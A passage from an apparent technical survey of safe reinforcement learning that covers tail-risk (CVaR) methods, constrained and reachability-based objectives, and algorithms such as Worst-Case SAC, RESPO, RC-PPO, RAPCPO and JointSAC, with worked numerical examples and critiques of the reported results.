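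Schneider and colleagues still saw the intended behaviour, possibly because a walking robot passes through many uncertain states before it falls. Their policy receives the risk level as an input, so an operator can change it after training. On a simulated obstacle course with the cautious setting, the robot walked slowly, descended steep stairs safely on every attempt, and would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. With the risk-seeking setting, it attempted all of these obstacles and often fell. They also tested the policy on a real robot, using steps of varying heights. With risk-neutral settings, the average return was 27.62, compared with 27.86 for ordinary PPO and 21.1 for a distributional version of SAC. The quantitative comparison of risk levels used only one training run per method.

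*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) also makes the risk level an input to both the actor and the critic. SQRL outperformed this method on safety.

### Worst-Case SAC

Worst-Case SAC maximises reward while limiting the CVaR of a separate cost. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describes two versions. The first assumes that the total cost follows a Gaussian distribution, so the critic only has to learn a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The average of the worst fraction α is then

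CVaR = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(α) is its α quantile. The factor that multiplies σ is 0.80 for the worst 50% and 1.755 for the worst 10%.

Suppose a policy's cost is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the budget is 15. The mean is within the budget, and so is the average of the worst 50% of outcomes, at 14.0. The average of the worst 10% is 10 + 1.755 × 5 = 18.8, which exceeds the budget. To bring that average within the budget at the same mean, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 2.8.

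The mean critic Q learns from the ordinary additive update. For the variance, a second network learns from the target

(c + γQ(s′,a′))² + γ²Var(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)²

where c is the immediate cost. The first and last terms together capture how much the expected total depends on the next state, and the middle term adds the variance from later steps. The actor's loss includes the estimated CVaR times a weight, a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the CVaR is over budget.

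The critics learn discounted costs, so Yang also converts the budget to a discounted one, assuming that costs are spread evenly over the episode. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 15 over 1,000 steps becomes 1.5. If the 15 units of cost occur in consecutive steps, one per step, their discounted total at the start of that run is 14.0, far above the converted budget. The limit used in training can therefore differ greatly from the limit on the whole episode.

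Yang tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a goal and incurred a cost of 1 for each step in a hazardous area. The cost limit was 15, and Yang evaluated each method on 300 test episodes across three training runs.

| Method | Mean cost | Average of worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a cost limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC with a limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
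| Worst-Case SAC, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst-Case SAC, worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst-Case SAC, worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Limiting the mean cost reduced it but made the worst episodes much worse than with no limit. Nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes, which averaged 141.8 and so contributed 14.2 to the overall mean. Only the agent trained on the worst 10% of episodes kept their cost within the budget, and it had the lowest return.

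Costs concentrated in a few episodes do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and the formula can underestimate their tail. The second version of Worst-Case SAC therefore uses a quantile critic, which takes a fraction as input and returns the corresponding cost quantile. To estimate the CVaR, it averages the critic's outputs for random fractions between 1 − α and 1. The printed algorithm instead draws fractions between α and 1, which for α = 0.1 would average the highest 90% of costs.

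In a toy problem whose cost distribution has two separate peaks, the Gaussian version exceeded the budget at strict risk levels, but the quantile version did not. The table compares the two versions on three navigation tasks with a limit on cost in the worst 50% of outcomes, using ten training runs each.

| Task | Budget | Gaussian: tail cost | Gaussian: return | Quantile: tail cost | Quantile: return |
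|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 8 | 7.3 | 0.66 | 7.2 | 0.40 |
| Several hazards | 25 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 9.2 |
| Car, buttons and moving obstacles | 25 | 63.0 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 0.6 |

The quantile version always met the budget, but it achieved very little on the hardest task. Yang attributes the difference between the versions mainly to the inaccurate Gaussian shape, but the shape cannot fully explain it. When both versions limited only the mean cost, which does not depend on the shape, the Gaussian version still exceeded the budget on the second task, with a mean cost of 40.4 against 23.4 for the quantile version. The quantile critic must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by estimating the mean better.

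### Risk over the whole episode or at every step

CVaR can apply once to the total return of an episode (static risk) or again at every step (dynamic risk). The two can lead to different actions. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) shows this with a two-step problem. The version below uses the paper's numbers, with costs converted to rewards.

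An episode returns 5 with probability 90%. Otherwise, the agent reaches a state where it can choose a safe action that returns 0 or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. The objective is to maximize the 10% CVaR of the return.

- Before the episode starts, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those that reach the choice. Planning to gamble gives them an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and planning to play safe gives 0. The gamble is better.
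- Once the agent reaches the choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all −2, so playing safe is better.

An agent that recalculates the 10% CVaR at each state therefore abandons its plan. The risk-averse DQN does this because it ranks actions by the tail of the remaining return. In this example it chooses the safe action, which gives a whole-episode CVaR of 0 when 0.7 was possible.

To follow the original plan, the agent has to remember how the episode has gone so far. The whole-episode CVaR of a return G is the largest value, over all thresholds b, of

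b − (the expected value of max(0, b − G))/α

For the delivery route with α = 0.2, b = 10 gives 10 − (0.1 × 60)/0.2 = −20, as before. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall below b. An engineer can therefore add the running total to the state, give the shortfall as a penalty at the end of the episode, train with DQN, SAC or PPO, and search for the best b. When the agent reaches the choice in the two-step problem with b = 5, the average shortfall is 4.3 for the gamble and 5 for playing safe, so the agent gambles as planned.

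*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) describes recent work that adds the running total to the state. Another approach splits the problem by risk level. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that this approach can fail because different initial risk levels can require incompatible actions in the same state.

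Dynamic risk avoids these problems. The value of a state is the tail average of r + γV(s′) over the possible next states, so the best policy depends only on the current state, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains. Estimating the tail average used to require simulating many next states from every state visited. Coache and colleagues developed a loss function for learning it from ordinary episodes.

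The drawback of dynamic CVaR is that its caution compounds with each step. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of losing 1. The average loss in the worst 10% of episodes is about 2.8. Dynamic CVaR uses the worst 10% of outcomes at every step, which gives a loss of 10, even though that happens in only one episode in ten billion. For long episodes, it can be almost as cautious as planning for the worst case.

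Another option is the entropic risk measure, which averages an exponential of the return and then takes a logarithm. Without discounting, computing it step by step gives the same result as computing it over the whole episode, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. A larger coefficient makes the measure more cautious. For the delivery route, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the measure from 2.1 to −27. The coefficient is harder to interpret than "the worst 10%". *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) trains an off-policy actor-critic on this measure and adds mechanisms to stabilise the critic. The method learned risk-averse policies with high returns on continuous control tasks.

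### When the critic itself is uncertain

Dabney and colleagues point out that a distributional critic represents randomness in the environment rather than uncertainty in its estimates. In a state unlike any in the training data, its outputs may be close together and all wrong. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of critics from different starting weights and use their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty.

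Suppose three cost critics estimate the tail cost of an action as 10, 20 and 30. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is about 8, so a cautious agent could use 28, the mean plus one standard deviation. One baseline in the SQRL experiments used an ensemble of reward critics in this cautious way.

OQ-SAC, the method in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), does the opposite while collecting data. It has three reward critics and three quantile cost critics, and it shifts the agent's actions towards those with high optimistic rewards and low optimistic costs. In the example, its cost estimate would be 12. This encourages the agent to try actions that may be safer than they look, but it could be dangerous on real hardware. The actor trains on the ensemble means. OQ-SAC adapts the ORAC algorithm (McCarthy et al., 2025).

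An ensemble is useful only if its members differ. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) adds noise to the reward critics' training updates to keep them diverse, and uses a quantile critic for costs. The method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a newer benchmark based on Safety Gym, and reduced costs by 19% to 63% in the benchmark's velocity tasks. However, Tetteh and Fleming note that these are mean costs, which do not show whether the worst episodes improved.

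Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a budget of 25 per episode. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In one case the mean cost was 19, within the budget, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

None of the stricter methods tried next, including a reach-avoid critic and a quantile critic with a CVaR penalty, brought the tail cost within budget on navigation tasks with many hazards. As the penalties grew, the return fell almost to zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130.

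Results were much better on four tasks in which simulated robots had to move without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC kept the worst 10% within budget in every training run on three of them and in four of five runs on the other, but it failed on all four navigation tasks in the same comparison. On the two speed-limit tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested the components separately, the method stayed safe when they removed either the tail penalty or the optimistic exploration. Setting a lower limit on the mean also worked in single runs. The easier speed-limit tasks therefore provide little evidence that CVaR or an ensemble was necessary.

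Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail of rare bad outcomes only if episodes that are both safe and successful are common. On one button-pressing task, only 7% of test episodes were safe. They caution that every success was on a speed-limit task and every failure on a navigation task, so another difference between the two types of task could explain the results.

Tail control may still be possible in navigation despite these failures. Yang's quantile agents met their CVaR limits on similar tasks, but they trained for 4.5 million steps instead of 1 million and had to control only the worst 50% of episodes. Testing the worst 10% after longer training would show which difference matters.

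## Combining cumulative reward with a safety requirement

A useful drone has to deliver parcels without wasting its battery and also stay out of the no-fly zone. Deliveries and energy use add up over time, so they fit in a cumulative reward, but including violations in the same weighted sum would again mean guessing how much reward to subtract for each one. The methods below avoid that guess, at least in their exact form, by keeping the safety requirement separate from the reward.

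### A cost budget and a Lagrange multiplier

The most common approach is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a cost c alongside the reward, such as 1 for every step inside the no-fly zone. If J_r and J_c are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost, the problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. PPO and SAC have no way to enforce a constraint, so PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. They look for the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the maximum over policies of

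J_r(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d )

by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the actor on reward minus λ times cost. A second critic, trained with the ordinary additive update, estimates the cost.
2. Hold the actor fixed and set λ ← max( 0, λ + η( J_c − d ) ), where η is a small step size.

Suppose the budget is 10, the current cost is 30 and η = 0.01. The penalty weight λ then rises by 0.2 per round, so violations are penalized more heavily. If the cost later drops to 6, λ falls by 0.04 per round. Training therefore tunes λ, which an engineer would otherwise have to guess.

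Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that solving this problem is equivalent to solving the CMDP if at least one policy is strictly safe, meaning its cost is below the budget. With a budget of zero, no policy meets this condition, because costs are never negative. Step 2 can then only raise λ, so the penalty for early mistakes never comes down. Ganai, Gong and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with a zero budget in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and it had few violations but earned almost no reward.

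A positive budget has a different problem. It limits only the average cost over all episodes and starting positions. Suppose half of the drone's flights start in open space and have zero cost, while the other half start beside the no-fly zone and cut through it at a cost of 20. The average cost is 10, which is within the budget, although half the flights break the rule. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) points out that individual violations can remain even at the exact optimum, so better training would not remove them. Limiting the tail of the cost distribution instead of the mean reduces the problem but still allows some violations.

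### Reward where safety is possible, recovery elsewhere

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) replaces the average cost with a safety value. It calls a state feasible if some policy can stay safe from there forever. If V_r is the policy's cumulative reward value and V_g is its safety value, the objective depends on where the agent starts:

| Starting state | Maximise | Requirement |
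|---|---|---|
| Feasible | V_r(s) | V_g(s) ≥ 0 |
| Infeasible | V_g(s) | None |

In a deterministic environment, an exact solution never violates the safety requirement when it starts from a feasible state. The flights that start beside the no-fly zone would have to go around it, however safe the other flights are.

RCRL's objective for infeasible states is less satisfactory. Suppose the wind has blown the drone into the zone, where its margin is −1, and the only way out leads through a spot with a margin of −1.2. The objective compares only the worst margin on each path, which is −1 for hovering and −1.2 for leaving, so the drone hovers forever. A summed cost works better here because it favors leaving. If the cost at each step is the depth of the violation and γ = 0.99, the total is 100 for hovering and 1 + 0.99 × 1.2, or about 2.2, for leaving.

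Ganai and colleagues identify this problem and a related one in training. If the agent shortens a violation without changing its worst moment, V_g stays the same, so the agent gets no credit for the improvement. Their method, RESPO (Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization), therefore uses the summed cost V_c as both the constraint and the recovery objective. In feasible states it requires V_c = 0, which rules out every violation because costs are never negative.

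RESPO also works in random environments, where feasibility is a matter of degree. It trains a network p(s) to estimate the probability of ever violating the constraint, with the same kind of discounted target as SQRL. The actor then maximises

(1 − p)( V_r − λV_c ) − pV_c

For a fixed p, dividing this expression by 1 − p gives cost a penalty weight of λ + p/(1 − p) relative to reward. With λ = 2, this weight is 2 when p = 0, 3 when p = 0.5, 11 when p = 0.9 and 101 when p = 0.99. RESPO thus resembles a Lagrangian method whose penalty weight grows as failure becomes more likely.

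The probability p should describe the safest available policy, not the current one, so Ganai and colleagues give the critics the highest learning rate, followed by the actor, p, and the multiplier. When p's learning rate was too high, p described the current policy instead. When it was too low, the multiplier could grow very large while p was still adjusting. In both cases the agent became too cautious and earned less reward.

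With finitely many states and suitable learning rates, RESPO provably converges to a locally optimal policy for its objective. In a deterministic environment with γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy also returns to the feasible region whenever it can, at the lowest discounted cost. But RESPO still has a zero budget, so its multiplier λ can only rise. If no policy can remove all risk, λ grows until it reaches the upper limit set in the code. The printed algorithm subtracts the multiplier's update where it should add it, which would make λ fall after violations.

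Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on simulated robots with up to 76 observation dimensions. RESPO generally earned the highest reward among the safety methods while keeping violations low. Safety methods that earned more reward had several times as many violations. On a button-pressing task, for example, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. A version of RCRL that used p but kept the worst violation as its safety value also had very high costs, which supports using a summed cost instead.

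Another test had two drones pass through a tunnel that was wide enough for only one at a time. They had to avoid the walls and stay at least 0.5 metres apart, preferably within 0.8 metres of each other. With RESPO, the drones never touched the walls and usually kept the minimum distance, but they exceeded the 0.8-metre limit while one waited for the other. PPO-Lagrangian and RCRL both hit the walls.

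### Several safe actions and a diffusion policy

A drone heading straight for a tree can avoid it by steering 30° left or right. A Gaussian actor that covers both options puts its mean in the middle, where the tree is. If it covers only one side, it may miss a better route on the other.

*Safe Score Matching* describes a 2026 version of reachability-constrained learning that replaces the Gaussian actor with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. A diffusion policy can give high probability to several separate actions and little to the actions between them.

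The training target depends on the safety critic:

- In a feasible state, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ_r), where Q_r is its reward value, but only actions with a non-negative safety value are allowed. Training follows the gradient of the reward critic.
- In an infeasible state, the probability is proportional to exp(βQ_g), where Q_g is the action's safety value. Training follows the gradient of the safety critic, towards less severe violations.

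The coefficients α and β control how strongly the policy favours the best actions. In one test, a simulated quadrotor passed its obstacles on either side from almost the same starting position. Across tasks with quadrotors and an F-16 jet, the method performed best or nearly best and rarely classified unsafe states as safe. The Lagrangian baseline behaved less safely, and the other reachability methods tended to be more cautious. On two speed-limit tasks, the diffusion policy had the lowest cost of the methods compared and competitive reward.

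The theory assumes deterministic dynamics and exact critics. In infeasible states, the method uses RCRL's worst-violation objective, so it could also learn to hover inside the zone. Li and colleagues say that this part of the objective does not guarantee recovery.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

RC-PPO, whose advantage estimates "Adapting PPO" explains, finds the cheapest way to reach a goal without failing. Success is the requirement, and the sum is a cost to minimise. The algorithm adds two numbers to the state s. The first, y, is 1 while the agent has stayed safe and −1 after any failure. The second, z, is the remaining cost budget, which changes after each step:

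z ← z − c(s,a)

The agent succeeds if it reaches a state where

min( l(s), Cy, z ) ≥ 0

Here l is the target margin and C is a positive constant. The condition holds only if the agent is at the goal, has never failed and has not exceeded its budget.

Suppose a delivery flight has three steps, which cost 3, 4 and 2. If the budget z starts at 10, it falls to 7, 3 and 1, and the flight succeeds. If z starts at 8, it ends at −1 and the flight fails. The smallest starting budget that works is 9, the flight's total cost. If no route has a lower cost, 9 is also the minimum cost of the task.

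RC-PPO finds this number in two phases. During training, it draws a random starting budget for each episode, so a single actor and critic learn the whole range. After training, it uses bisection to find the smallest z for which the critic predicts success. In the example, with a range from 0 to 16, it would first try 8, which is too small, and then 12, which is enough. About 11 evaluations of the critic narrow the answer to within 0.01. RC-PPO has to repeat the search in every new state, unless another network learns to predict the result.

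A larger budget never makes success harder, so with exact values there is only one point where failure turns into success. Errors in a learned critic can create several such points, and the bisection may find the wrong one.

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* compares RC-PPO with other methods on six simulated tasks. When the baselines received a reward only at the goal, RC-PPO had the highest success rate on every task. When the baselines also received rewards for getting closer to the goal, RC-PPO's success rates were comparable to the best, and its costs were up to 57% lower. On the pendulum task, RC-PPO built up speed by swinging back and forth, so it took longer to reach the upright position but used much less energy. In a simulated city with wind, its quadrotor first flew downwind, which was faster and had a lower cost.

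#### Could better weights have closed the gap?

The researchers trained PPO with a grid of 75 weight combinations to check whether the baselines had just used bad weights. They varied the goal reward from 2 to 20,000, the penalty for each step outside the goal from 1 to 10,000, and the weight on the running cost from 0.1 to 10. RC-PPO outperformed the grid's best trade-offs between success and cost. The grid did not vary a separate penalty for safety violations, so it mainly tests the balance between reaching the goal and saving energy.

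The paper also gives an example that no single weight can solve. The agent starts at A or B with equal probability:

| Start | Choice | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goal 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Goal 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | Goal 3 | 30 | 20 |
| B | Give up | 0 | 0 |

The lowest-cost way to always succeed is to choose goal 1 from A and goal 3 from B. An agent that maximises reward minus w times cost chooses goal 1 from A only if w is above 1 and goal 3 from B only if w is below 2/3, so no value of w produces both choices.

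A CMDP with an average budget of 20, exactly what the right policy costs, does not help either. Its best policy chooses goal 2 from A and gives up on a third of the attempts from B. This earns an average reward of 16.7, compared with 15 for the right policy. (The paper prints 23.33 because it leaves out a factor of one half.)

However, the example depends on goal 2 having twice the reward of goal 1. If every goal has a reward of 20, any positive weight below 2/3 gives the right policy. More generally, a weighted sum works in a deterministic environment without discounting if every goal has the same reward, that reward is larger than the total penalty for any necessary trip, and a failure ends the episode without a reward.

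Discounting makes this harder. With γ = 0.99 and a goal reward of 20,000, each step of delay can reduce the discounted reward by up to 200, so the agent hurries even if a slower route would save energy. A small goal reward weakens this incentive but may not make reaching the goal worthwhile. This may partly explain why no combination in the grid matched RC-PPO's slow, low-energy pendulum policy.

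#### Random costs

RC-PPO's theory assumes deterministic dynamics. Suppose a flight usually costs 5 but costs 50 one time in ten because of strong wind. A budget must be at least 50 to cover every flight, although the average cost is 9.5. If the unspent budget at the goal is the smallest of the three margins and the critic averages it, the critic accepts any budget above 9.5. With a budget of 10, for example, one flight in ten would overspend by 40.

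The researchers tested RC-PPO's robustness by adding noise to the actions on the pendulum task. The table shows the additional cumulative cost for RC-PPO and for the cheapest baseline that reached the goal reliably:

| Noise | RC-PPO | Cheapest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 92.0 |
| Small | 41.4 | 93.6 |
| Large | 132.9 | 150.2 |

RC-PPO reached the goal every time and still had the lowest cost, but its advantage fell from 62% to 12%. The pendulum task has no forbidden region, so the test does not measure how noise affects safety.

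Even without noise, RC-PPO may give a safe policy and an unsafe one the same value if neither can reach the goal. A drone that cannot complete its delivery therefore has no clear incentive to avoid the no-fly zone.

### Requiring a probability of success

RAPCPO, an algorithm by Pan and colleagues (ICML 2026) that builds on PPO, handles randomness by requiring the agent to succeed with at least a chosen probability. Where this probability is achievable, the agent minimises cost while meeting the requirement. Elsewhere, it tries to make success more likely.

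The critic uses a target margin of M at the goal and a negative one elsewhere. The safety margin is −M in a failed state and M elsewhere. The update is

V(s) ← min( g(s), max( l(s), γ × the expected value of V(s′) ) )

If V is positive, V/M is a lower bound on the probability of success. But if success is certain and takes 100 steps, discounting lowers V/M to 0.37 at γ = 0.99, which is too low to meet a 50% requirement.

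RAPCPO therefore divides V/M by the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal. In this example the average is also 0.37, so the corrected estimate is 1. A separate network learns this average from successful runs, and its errors affect the estimated probability. For example, if the network returns half the true average, the estimated probability doubles. Pan and colleagues do not certify the corrected estimate, although RAPCPO uses it in training.

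Reducing cost can make success less likely. When the policy gradients for cost and success conflict, RAPCPO removes the part of each that opposes the other. According to Pan and colleagues, this typically keeps the probability of success above the required level.

With a required probability of 50% and the same number of training iterations, RAPCPO reached the goal more often than RC-PPO on two tasks:

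| Task | RC-PPO | RAPCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot among hazards | 62.3% | 78.5% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Both tasks are deterministic, so these results show faster learning but not better handling of randomness. The more relevant tests added 10% random noise to the actions of two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. RAPCPO had lower costs and higher success rates than every baseline, including RC-PPO trained for twice as many iterations. It reached the goal in 94% of runs with Hopper and 80% with HalfCheetah.

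On the Hopper task, the required probability worked more like a tuning parameter than a guarantee. When it was set to 0, the robot stayed near its starting point to save energy. Any value from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high success rate at a moderate cost. At 0.8 and above, the cost rose sharply but the success rate barely improved.

### One value for reward and safety

Rao and colleagues combine both objectives in a single Bellman update. It uses two critics. The safety critic Y estimates the safety value of the current policy, and the joint critic Q chooses the actions. Without disturbances, the joint update is:

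Q(s,a) ← (1 − γ) min( r, Kg ) + γ min( r + the expected value of max Q(s′,a′), Y(s,a) )

Here g is the safety margin, K scales it, and rewards are never negative. The safety critic uses the discounted safety update from Fisac and colleagues, but replaces g with Kg and the maximum with the joint critic's preferred action.

In the update for Q, Y limits how much future reward can count. If Y and Kg are both high enough, neither minimum has any effect. The update then reduces to r plus γ times the next value, which is the ordinary rule for a sum. If Y is negative, no amount of future reward can compensate. The table shows three cases with γ = 0.9, assuming that Kg is larger than r:

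| Action | r | Expected best next value | Y | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with plenty of room | 1 | 5 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Safe but close to danger | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Leads to failure | 3 | 8 | −4 | −3.3 |

The third action has the highest reward but the lowest value. The second action is safe and has the same reward as the first, but it loses most of its value because Y is too small. The method therefore needs the scaling factor K.

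#### How large the margin has to be

To leave the rewards of safe actions intact, the scaled safety value must be at least as large as any reward total it might limit. Let R be the maximum reward per step and δ the safety slack, which is the lowest unscaled safety value in the safe region under any of the safe policies that the theorem considers. The theorem requires

K ≥ (2 − γ)R / ( (1 − γ)δ )

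With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K would have to be 1.01 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 1,010. The largest possible total is 101, an immediate reward of 1 plus discounted future rewards of up to 100, and 1,010 times the slack of 0.1 is also 101. With γ = 0.999, K would have to be 10,010.

If the slack is zero, no finite K is enough. This matters for physical systems, whose safety value can be close to zero at the edge of the safe region. Rao and colleagues show that, under an additional condition, the loss of reward with zero slack shrinks to zero as K grows.

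#### What the theorem assumes

Each critic's update is a contraction when the other critic and the policy are held fixed. But a small change in Q can change the preferred action, which can abruptly change Y and therefore Q. Rao and colleagues handle this with two timescales. The safety critic learns quickly enough to keep up with the policy, while the joint critic learns more and more slowly by comparison.

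They prove that the joint critic converges to the highest return possible among policies that always stay safe, even against the worst disturbances. The main assumptions are:

- The numbers of states, actions and disturbances are finite, and the value estimates stay bounded.
- The training targets are correct on average, and the ratio of the joint critic's step size to the safety critic's shrinks to zero.
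- Learning settles close to a set of Q functions whose policies are already safe.
- For every action that could leave the safe region, the safety critic gives a clearly negative value for at least one disturbance that causes this.
- K meets the condition above, and the slack is positive.

In a random environment, the assumption about the safety critic is hard to satisfy because of the averaging error described earlier. If an action leads to a safety value of 5 with probability 99% and −1 with probability 1%, the average is 4.94 and the critic may label the action safe. The theorem assumes that such cases do not occur. It also applies only to the final policy, so the agent may still fail during training.

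Rao and colleagues checked the theory on a double integrator with 60,379 states and 9 actions. The agent had to stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward was highest just outside this limit. The table shows how far the average return fell short of the best safe policy:

| Scaling factor K | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.61 |
| 5,000 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 |
| 20,000 | 0 |

There were no violations at any of these values of K, so a small K reduced the return but not safety. The method needed a very large K to be competitive. A simpler method trained the two critics separately and chose the most rewarding action that the safety critic allowed. Its average shortfall was only 0.30.

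#### JointSAC in practice

JointSAC replaces the tables with neural networks. It builds on ISAACS, the SAC-style method that trains a controller against an adversary. Rao and colleagues tested it on 11 simulated locomotion tasks in which the adversary pushed the robot's body. The robot had to stay upright in all of them and also obey a speed limit in eight of them. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran 300 test episodes per seed, or 1,500 per task.

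JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 per episode on every task. It earned the highest average reward on six of them. On the other five, at least one baseline earned more. The table shows these tasks, with the average reward followed by the average cost in brackets:

| Task | JointSAC | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,870 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant speed limit, v0 | 941 (0.00) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
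| HalfCheetah speed limit, v0 | 1,783 (0.00) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| HalfCheetah speed limit, v1 | 2,238 (0.00) | 2,296 (0.36) | 1,687 (0.47) |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 (0.00) | 506 (0.60) | 1,000 (0.00) |

On the first four tasks, the higher reward came with more violations. On the pendulum task, SAC-Lagrangian and a separately trained safety filter both scored 1,000 with no violations. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 152.87 does not reflect a typical run, because its standard deviation of 341 across five seeds is what one very bad run and four nearly safe ones would produce.

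The comparison favours JointSAC in two ways. Both Lagrangian baselines had a budget of zero, so their multipliers could only rise. For each task, Rao and colleagues also chose the largest K that caused no violations or unstable training, so they tuned K on the property they were testing. A fairer test would also give the baselines small positive budgets and choose K on separate episodes.

JointSAC also departs from the theorem in its learning rates and its choice of K. The joint critic learns at half the rate of the safety critic throughout training, whereas the proof requires this ratio to shrink to zero. K ranges from 200 to 1,200. On the pendulum task, where the reward is 1 per step, K = 200 would meet the theorem's condition only if the slack were at least 0.505. Raising K usually increased the reward, but on Walker2d very large values made training unstable.

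With neural networks, a safe policy is also no longer guaranteed to stay safe as learning continues, because an update for one state can change the values of others. JointSAC still violated the safety requirement in rare cases. On the Hopper task, for example, its average cost was 0.03. A fall ends the episode in this task, so the robot fell in about 3% of the test episodes.

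## Choosing a network that can represent the objective

Most of the changes so far concern the training target, but a correct target does not help if the network cannot output the right value or its input omits something the value depends on. The table shows what each objective needs.

| Objective | DQN | SAC | PPO | Extra input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
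| Worst moment | New target | New target, without entropy | New target and advantage calculation | Lowest margin so far, in random environments |
| Reach-avoid | New target | New target, without entropy | New target and advantage calculation | Lowest margin and best score so far, in random environments |
| Terminal payoff | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Time left, if the deadline is real |
| Failure probability | New target | New target, without entropy | New target | None |
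| Tail risk | New output: several quantiles per action | New output: several quantiles per state and action | New output: several quantiles per state | Running total, for whole-episode risk |

The failure probability can also be learned without a new target, because a suitable final reward makes it an ordinary undiscounted sum of rewards. DQN and PPO can learn this sum without changes, and SAC only needs the entropy term removed from its critic.

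Where the table says "new target", the obstacle is an implementation convention. The same network can learn a sum or a minimum, but standard code computes a sum. SAC's entropy term and DQN's clipped rewards are also conventions. More training does not remove the limits imposed by a critic without an action input, an output that cannot be negative, or a missing input.

### Where the action goes

DQN returns one value per action, so it can compare all the actions in one pass. In the two-car game by Hsu and colleagues, each car can turn left, turn right or go straight, and the outcome depends on both choices. The network therefore outputs a 3 by 3 matrix, with one row for each of the attacker's actions. If positive values mean that the attacker succeeds, the attacker finds the lowest value in each row and picks the row where that value is highest.

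This design quickly becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. A robot arm with six joints and ten settings per joint has a million combined actions. Hsu and colleagues' network for the game has 512 units in its last hidden layer, and connecting that layer to a million outputs would take 512 million weights. If the opponent had the same choices, the matrix would have a trillion entries. Ten settings per joint is still a coarse approximation of continuous control.

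SAC's critic takes the action as an input, so an arm with six joints adds only six numbers to that input. The critic can score any action, including one that another program proposes. The robot-arm critic by Tabbara and colleagues receives the proposed movement of each joint and returns a safety score for each link of the arm. A soft minimum, a smooth approximation of the lowest score, then combines the scores, which makes sense because the least safe link determines how safe the whole arm is.

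Scoring an action is easier than finding a good one. SAC needs an actor to find good actions, and the actor improves by following the gradient of the critic's score, so it can get stuck at an action that is better than nearby actions but not the best.

Q-learning can handle continuous actions without an actor if the Q-function is designed so that its maximum is easy to find. In *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) train one network to propose a set of candidate actions for each state and another to value them. The value of any other action is an average of the candidates' values, weighted towards nearby candidates. This average cannot exceed the highest candidate value, so the highest-valued action is always one of the candidates.

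Suppose a drone is flying towards a tree, and the candidate actions are steering left (−1), going straight (0) and steering right (1), with safety values of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2. If we weight these values by the inverse of the squared distance and ignore a smoothing term, steering halfway to the right (0.5) gets an average of −0.17. The drone steers left, which has the highest value, but the critic still represents steering right as a separate safe option.

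Korkmaz and colleagues prove that this design can approximate any continuous Q function. Their method, Q3C, matched TD3 on standard control tasks and consistently beat actor-critic methods in environments that restrict the allowed actions. They used the additive target, but the design does not depend on it, so Q3C could also train on a safety target.

PPO's critic does not take an action as input. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* scores an action by the critic's value for the next state, but predicting that state before the robot acts requires a simulator or a learned dynamics model.

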